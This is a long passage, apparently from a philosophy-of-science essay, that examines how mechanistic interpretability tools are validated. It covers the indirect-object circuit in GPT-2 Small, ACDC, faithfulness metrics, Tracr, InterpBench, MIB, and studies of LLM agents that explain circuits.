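Particularist validation needs explanations that researchers already accept. For circuits, they have most often used an account of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed the answer, "Mary", to 26 components working together. Researchers still refer to this account. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares new findings about the same model with it.

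The components are attention heads, which move information between words. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At each word, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that word and the earlier ones, then copies information mainly from the words with the largest weights. Researchers say the head attends to those words. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately.

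Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size in a single sentence would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### How the circuit works

The proposed method is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

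1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads reach the same result by a longer route, much like the two components in the Ada Lovelace example. The previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after "John", and at the second "John" the induction heads find that mark.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information from the second "John" and steer the next group of heads away from that name.
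4. Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which mostly take over when the ordinary name movers are missing.

### The evidence for each role

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to one later part of the model with what it sends there on a sentence with three different names. They worked backwards from the output and first found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had a large effect on the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under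 20 per cent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Let p be +1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Let t be +1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Wang and colleagues tried all six combinations and found that the logit difference was roughly

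2.31p + 0.99t

With both signals reversed, the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

To test the early heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random word-pieces followed by the same 100 again, a text without names or grammar. Of all 144 heads, the two previous-token heads attended most strongly to the preceding word-piece. Two of the three duplicate-token heads were among the three that attended most strongly to an earlier copy of the current word-piece, but the third did not show this pattern. Wang and colleagues called two of the four induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns were blurred. They also say they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

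If the account is right that the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

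The evidence that these 26 heads are the whole circuit is weaker. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They kept eight of these as the backup heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They then froze every head outside the circuit at its average value on three-name sentences, and the logit difference stayed at 87 per cent of its normal value. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came even closer to the full model, so we can't use this score to decide which list is right.

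A more demanding test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike, as they should if the circuit is complete. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst combinations found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

### Scoring tools by whether they recover it

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a tool that automates the patching. ACDC starts with every connection between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a sentence with different names. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections are its proposed circuit.

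Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against the published circuit, counting 1,041 connections as correct and the model's more than 30,000 other connections as incorrect. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask that switches off as many components as it can without changing the predictions much, and HISP, which estimates each component's importance from gradients. The table gives each tool's AUROC for ranking correct connections above incorrect ones.

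| Replacement value and measure of change | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from another sentence, change in all predictions | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Value from another sentence, change in logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero, change in all predictions | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero, change in logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC is best in the first row and worst in the second, although the two rows differ only in the measure of change. HISP leads in the last three rows. On another task, however, HISP with zeros also had some success on a network with scrambled weights, which suggests it is prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

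The circuit used as the right answer is partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues had described links between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had mostly left for later work.

In one run, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the published circuit, but none was a negative name mover. A lower threshold recovered the negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The scoring counts the unlisted heads as errors by ACDC, but the published list may have missed them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they used as the right answers probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

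A clearer case is a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. ACDC left out two heads on the published list that were not relevant to the test data. It also included a head that the circuit's discoverers later added themselves. If ACDC had been scored against the original list, it would have been marked wrong for including that head.

Some later work drops these qualifications. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls the hand-made circuits "canonical ground-truths" and scores a new tool against them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuit for this task, but this does not match Conmy and colleagues' own account.

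### How switching heads off changes the score

Researchers can avoid relying on a published circuit by measuring how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as the benchmark MIB does. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. The 87 per cent came from replacing whole heads with average values at specific word positions. Researchers could instead use the value from one other sentence, cut individual connections or ignore the positions. Depending on these choices, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Cutting connections at specific positions corresponds best to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, and it gave a median score well above 100 per cent, which means that the circuit did the task better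 than the full model by that measure.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

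The choice of replacement helps define the task. An average over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, including the information that a name should come next, whereas zeros remove that as well. A researcher who uses zeros is looking for the components that make the model output a name at all, in addition to those that determine which name. Neither choice is wrong, but a tool can get a low score because it was applied to a slightly different task from the one used to produce the answer key.

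### An AI agent scored against six published circuits

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what each part does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave this job to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each component of a known circuit, the agent received example prompts and some initial measurements. It then proposed hypotheses, ran its own experiments and revised the hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls per component. It could inspect attention, patch activations and see which words a component's output made more likely. Claude then grouped components with similar functions. For comparison, the researchers also used a "one-shot" system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and gave an explanation straight away.

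Haklay and colleagues used six published analyses as answer keys. Two cover the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The others cover choosing an end year later than a start year, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent often agreed with the experts but did not consistently match them, and it did about as well as the one-shot system. This scoring gives the agent no credit for designing experiments to test its ideas.

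Some of the disagreements seem to be the experts' fault. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label is at best incomplete, though it may still be defensible, since 42 per cent could be high for a head in this model and the original claim concerned one task, not text in general. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing the head more accurately than the label does.

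Agreement can also be misleading, because Claude had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number. In the printed answer, it identified the name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous-token heads and induction heads correctly, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original terms. Claude could also guess a plausible method for the box-tracking task without running any experiments.

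To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results it received, using the formula

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are entirely shuffled. Both systems did much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so they must have been using the results. The noise should have made little difference if Claude were only reciting the published circuit. Below 0.7 their accuracy hardly changed, which could be due to memory or to a pattern that was still visible through the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to a random word. At α = 0.7, the correct name still gets at least 0.24 in every sentence, while most of the rest falls on a different word each time, so comparing ten sentences could reveal the pattern.

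The experiment rules out pure recitation, but memory may still have helped. The agent's instructions named the layer and head it was studying, so Claude might have needed only a little evidence to confirm what it remembered. The experiment can't show how well Claude would have done on a circuit it had never read about.

### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. The researchers separately swap the weights that determine where each head attends and those that determine what it copies. They measure how far the model's predictions move after each swap and average the two results to get a distance between the heads.

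They then calculate a silhouette score, which shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, s is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows average scores for five of the six analyses, leaving out the one on years because it has only one group of heads. The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts.

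| Task | Random | Expert | Agent | One-shot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The expert groupings score far better than random ones, though none scores very high. The agent's average score is lower than the experts' on every task, but its best run beats them on three, including acronyms, where it scores 0.30 and the expert grouping scores 0.16.

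Haklay and colleagues cite the positive correlations as evidence that the swap test captures something meaningful. But they proposed the test because expert explanations are unreliable, and they now defend it partly by its agreement with expert groupings. This is circular, but I don't think it is viciously so, because the swap distances are calculated without using the expert groupings. The two could have disagreed, and in Pythia-160M they showed almost no relationship. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, then used them to correct it, and Chisholm's particularist reasons in the same way.

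Thermometers had much more support than this, however. Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if nothing else explains it, and here the heads' layers might. The expert groups in GPT-2 Small largely follow the layers, with the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, the S-inhibition heads in 7 and 8, and the name movers in 9 and 10. Swapping heads from neighbouring layers may disturb the model less, whatever the heads do. The random groupings match the expert groups in size but don't control for layer, so they can't rule this out. Backup heads could also make a swap look harmless by compensating for it.

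Circularity is still a problem in the Pythia-160M result. The lack of correlation could mean that either the swap test or the expert grouping is poor, and we can't tell which from the comparison. The expert grouping is from the same analysis that contains the disputed previous-token head.

### When a finding is stronger than the test

A particularist could object that we shouldn't demand a general test, because some findings are better supported than any such test. Anyone can run GPT-2 Small on random word-pieces and see that head 4.11 attends from each one to the one before it. The claim that head 9.9 copies names rests on patching, the head's attention pattern and a calculation from its weights. If a general test implied that these claims were false, it would be more reasonable to doubt the test than the claims, as Moore would have done.

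I think the particularist is right about narrow claims like these. The faithfulness score has much less support, because it can range from below 0 to above 100 per cent depending on how researchers switch heads off.

But researchers need much more than a few secure claims to score a tool. They can call an extra head a mistake only if they know it plays no part in the task, and the incomplete results for the 26-head circuit give them little basis for saying so. A careful particularist would therefore mark ACDC down for missing head 9.9 but not for adding head 9.2.

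The published circuit is also not fully independent of ACDC, which automates the kind of patching that Wang and colleagues used to find it. Any blind spot in patching could therefore affect both. For example, patching one head at a time can miss a backup head, which matters only when other heads fail. A high score shows that software can repeat the researchers' procedure, which could save a lot of work, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure finds the right circuit.

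### A circuit published after training

One way to deal with memorisation is to use a circuit that could not have been in the models' training data. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tried this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). Most of their tests used models built around known programs, and they left out two models trained to contain the Mary-and-John circuit because an agent might have memorised the answer. They also tested their agent on an ordinary trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for adding three numbers. The paper describing that circuit was published after the reported training cut-offs of the models that powered the agent.

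The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but have little effect on the answer. Three people rated the agent's explanation of each component, and the majority's rating was final.

| Model powering the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is good evidence that an agent can work out a circuit without having memorised it, but it comes from only one circuit. Gemini's usual mistake was to assume that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer. Checking against the published circuit would have exposed that mistake only if the published circuit correctly identified the components that had a causal effect.

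Khan and colleagues wrote that answer key using their own interventions on the model, and one of them had also co-written the paper that identified the circuit. Other researchers have had little time to find mistakes in the key. They have studied the Mary-and-John circuit for years, but Claude has also had many chances to memorise that circuit from the published work.

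## Transformers built around a known program

Neuroscientists have no independent account of how a brain computes, so they cannot easily check their methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

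In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study damage to one part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A researcher who found one that stopped only Donkey Kong might call it the Donkey Kong transistor, but no transistor is specific to one game. Transistors make up simple parts such as adders, and a game fails if it needs the broken part. The measurements were correct, but only someone who already knows how the chip works would find it obvious that the natural reading of them is wrong.

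Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on complex artificial systems whose workings are known. Their removal experiment closely resembles switching off attention heads in a language model, so the advice applies to circuits too.

### Compiling a program into weights

GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention heads with MLPs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides transformers whose workings are known, as the 6502's are. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. The other selects, for each position in the text, some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

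This program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
previous   = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the text "xacx" it gives:

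| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and what each depends on.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-made parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
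5. Give every variable its own directions in the activations, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this program has 14 activations at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP writes is_x, and then an attention head attends evenly to the letters so far, which averages is_x to give frac_prevs. The network also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing and are included only because the standard design requires them.

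In these transformers, the researcher knows every variable, where the network stores it and which component computes it, whereas a planted watermark shows only which part of an image matters. But no training process would produce such weights. Most of the weights and activations are zero. Tracr also keeps every variable separate, while trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

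Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more natural by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions and froze all the other weights. The "x" program still worked with 6 activations per position instead of 14. Compressing a program that sorts numbers caused more trouble. The program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, so 7, 2 and 5 get places 2, 0 and 1. The compiled network has a separate on-off value for each possible place and stores place 2 as (0, 0, 1), while the compressed network seems to have stored the place as one number. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way.

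A little training made the labels inaccurate, even with nearly all the weights frozen. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this as a setback and advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

### Training a network to follow the program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted transformers that get their weights from training but still implement a known program. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. They start with an ordinary untrained transformer and decide in advance which of its components will implement each part of the program. The transformer has up to four heads per layer, more than the program needs, so that some stay outside the circuit.

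Training relies on the same swaps as activation patching. Write b for a base input, s for a second input, and P(b; V ← s) for the program's output on b when variable V takes the value it has on s. Write N for the network, C for the components assigned to V, U for a component assigned to nothing, and y for the correct answer on b. The training reduces three losses:

- matching loss: the difference between P(b; V ← s) and N(b; C ← s)
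- strictness loss: the difference between y and N(b; U ← s)
- behaviour loss: the difference between y and N(b)

For example, the "x" program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 on the base input "xacx". On the second input, "axxa", is_x is 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping those values into the program's run on "xacx" changes its output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The matching loss trains the network to give the same changed output when the researchers swap the MLP assigned to is_x. The strictness loss trains it to keep the original output when they swap a spare head.

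An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had no strictness loss. To see what can go wrong without one, suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components:

a = 3x + 2, u = x, v = −x

Only a belongs to the intended circuit. The network's answer is always right, and swapping a always has the intended effect, because u and v cancel. But if x is 1 and we swap in the value of u from an input where x is 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. A tool that correctly reported u as part of the network's computation would therefore be marked wrong by the answer key. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained networks by the earlier method and found that components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

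### Whether the planted circuit is really there

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until, on held-out inputs, every swap inside the circuit gave the program's answer and every swap outside it left the answer unchanged. They then measured the effect of swapping each component separately in these models and the Mary-and-John one. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of the answers, and at most 1 per cent in all but two of the models. In 11 of the models, swapping any component inside the circuit changed nearly every answer. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the components of the published circuit had an average effect of 0.028 on the same scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for the others, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

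The results are less consistent when components are switched off in other ways. When Gupta and colleagues set single components to zero, half of the 16 models still showed no effect outside the circuit. But in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the answers. Part of the reason may be that a component can add the same amount on every input. If a head always adds 0.3 and a later layer adjusts for it, swapping the head's output between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the 0.3. The researchers concede that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable.

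That explanation does not account for the results of their harshest check, in which they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values at once. Replacing constant components with their averages would have changed nothing. The 14 classification models kept 63 to 100 per cent of their accuracy. The model for the "x" program never came within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and it came within 0.1 only 28.9 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues attribute the losses to the unfamiliar activations that such a drastic change produces. Small effects may also add up, or components may compensate for one another, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. The original training swapped only one outside component at a time, so it cannot rule out either possibility. For 69 models added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside components together to discourage backups.

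The planted circuit is therefore most reliable as an answer key for the kind of intervention used in training. A tool that sets components to zero might flag a head outside that circuit because zeroing the head does change the model's output.

### How the circuit-finding tools ranked

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five tools by their AUROC for ranking the circuit's connections above the others. The first two were ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues had already compared on published circuits. The third was a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks connections instead of whole components. The fourth, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching each connection by multiplying the change in the patched value by the gradient, which avoids a separate experiment for each connection. The fifth, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG),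 averages the gradient over several steps between the original and patched values, which helps when the response is nonlinear.

The table compares each tool with ACDC. The middle column is the probability that ACDC's score on a random model is higher than the other tool's score on a random model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Tool | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
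| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the original Subnetwork Probing, which had looked about as good as ACDC on the published circuits. ACDC's advantage over the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks connections is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and conclude from this that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to establish that.

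The ranking may also reflect how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients and suspect that training them to a perfect score on every swap caused this. Plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing depend on gradients, whereas ACDC does not. If ordinary models have larger gradients, the tools that did badly in this test could do better on ordinary models.

The evidence that these models resemble ordinary ones is fairly thin. For the "x" program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights with that of a transformer ordinarily trained on the task. The KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for their InterpBench model. But this comparison ignores how the weights are arranged within each matrix. In a better check, they removed the parts of each model that ACDC rejected, at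 many thresholds, and measured the accuracy that remained. The results correlated with those of ordinarily trained networks at 0.80 for the InterpBench models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. The ordinary networks in this comparison were also tiny and performed a single task.

Gupta and colleagues admit that their models are small, but they argue that the benchmark is a worst-case test, so a tool that fails on it will not be faithful on a large language model either. This inference depends on the transfer premise as much as the optimistic inference that a tool that passes will be faithful on a large model. Small gradients could make a tool fail on these models but not on others, just as Integrated Gradients failed on a hand-set network with cancelling features but did well on its trained counterpart.

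### Faithfulness scores beside a planted circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put a general test and a planted answer side by side in one benchmark. The general test applies to four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Let m be the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that fits the altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

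f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component patched. If m is 3 for the full network, −1 for the fully patched one and 5 for some circuit, then f = 6/4 = 1.5, so the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full network does.

A large circuit can score well simply by including almost everything. Mueller and colleagues therefore ask each tool for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the connections, and plot f against the share k that each keeps. They calculate two areas:

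CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. The table gives an example with fewer sizes.

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, f | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.025 | 0.225 |
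| Tool B, f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. For tool A, CPR is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.025. Tool A does better on CPR because its small circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, while tool B does better on CMD because its circuits behave like the model. CMD is closer to faithfulness as defined earlier, and CPR is suited to finding the components that help.

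Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 5 per cent of the connections, the only ones a person might be able to read, cover 5 per cent of the horizontal axis, while half of the axis lies between the last two points. If a tool's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network, the line joining those two points gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores that random circuits got on GPT-2.

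Neither area shows whether a circuit is complete, because that requires knowing everything that belongs in it. Mueller and colleagues therefore used the InterpBench method to train another model with a simplified Mary-and-John circuit planted in it, and calculated each tool's AUROC for the model's connections. The table shows some of the results for the Mary-and-John task. Qwen 2.5 is a language model about four times the size of GPT-2 Small.

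| Tool | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 |
| EAP with swapped values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
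| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Exact patching had the best CMD and CPR of any tool on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC, 0.28, where random ranking would score 0.5. It tended to rank planted connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each connection separately, which can miss what happens when several fail together.

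Across all ten tools in the benchmark, the rank correlation between AUROC on the planted circuit and either score on GPT-2 is about −0.03, so the two kinds of validation rank the tools differently. With CMD on Qwen 2.5, the correlation is about 0.65. The disagreement therefore cannot be attributed to the scores alone, because the networks differ too. Comparing CMD with AUROC on the planted model would separate the two effects, but the benchmark's tables don't include that comparison. Small differences in AUROC are also unreliable, because there is only one planted model and random rankings scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5.

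A comparison between two versions of the same tool, EAP, is more informative. The version that uses average values does slightly better on the planted circuit than the version that uses swapped values (0.78 against 0.73), but far worse on GPT-2's CMD (0.29 against 0.03). Mueller and colleagues expected swapped values to do better on CMD because the evaluation also swaps values. A tool can therefore get a good faithfulness score partly because its settings match the test's, and the planted-circuit results give no evidence that those settings find more of the right connections.

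Another part of MIB scores tools that look for a particular variable inside a model, such as the carry in addition. If a model carries a one when it adds 17 and 25, replacing its carry variable with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Llama 3.1 the best tool produced the expected answers 54 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, and the results on Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form these tools cannot find. A low score could therefore mean that the tool is bad or that the assumption about the model is false. In the same part of the benchmark, directions from sparse autoencoders generally did no better than plain activations.

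### What the shared task added

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several existing tools. Another recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign, since these helped on some samples and hurt on others. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

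The entries scored well on the benchmark's own metrics. The best combination of tools reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs, MIB's strongest all-round tool. Several older tools already had a CMD of 0.03, which left little room for improvement. A tool that did well on one model could do poorly on another. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen 2.5.

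The table gives no planted-circuit score for any new method. The results of Arad and colleagues therefore show that people can improve the faithfulness scores quickly, but not whether the new methods find more of a circuit known to be there. The missing scores matter most for CPR, where a value of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model they are meant to explain.

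### A language model with readable units

Every planted circuit so far belongs to a model that does one small job. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on ordinary sentences instead, using a design meant to make its parts readable. The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and computes

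MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps the 8 largest and sets the rest to zero. The output is thus a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. With so few neurons active at a time, each has to specialise. The model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with an eighth as many neurons.

To measure readability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron, then use only that description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new passages. Its guesses were right 86.6 per cent of the time over 100 neurons, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in the ordinary model of equal ability. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the point in a story where someone learns a lesson.

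The model also has small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting all but 11 MLP neurons to zero preserved 95.6 per cent of that probability. Across 16 such sentences, the circuits that preserved at least 95 per cent had a median of 12 neurons. But a sufficient circuit may not be necessary. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet removing them left 90.5 per cent of the original probability, so other neurons must also be able to produce the prediction.

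Korznikov and colleagues used the neurons as an answer key for two tools. One is a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of an MLP. The other, a transcoder, has a similar dictionary but predicts those outputs from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 directions and used eight at a time, so a perfect answer was within reach. The score is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

where the uᵢ are the N vectors that the neurons add to the output and the rⱼ are the learned directions. Each true vector is compared with whichever learned direction comes closest. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. Taking the best of 8,192 matches inflates the score, and purely random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would already get about 0.24.

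The test may favour the transcoder, which has almost the same design as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues responded to this concern by varying how many directions the tools use and how they select them. The transcoder still led in every variation, scoring 0.661 against 0.378 with four directions, for example, so its lead doesn't require an exact match of design. But every version was still a single wide layer of sparse units, like the MLP, so the advantage might shrink on a network built differently.

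Korznikov and colleagues describe their answer key as ground truth in two senses. In the structural sense, the MLP's output is a sum of known vectors from a known set of active neurons. This is certain, but it is also true of ordinary transformers, except that many more neurons are active at once. It also doesn't make single neurons the right units. Suppose two neurons always fire together and equally strongly, and add vectors of equal length at right angles. A tool that returns one combined direction describes their combined output perfectly with fewer parts, but that direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with each true vector.

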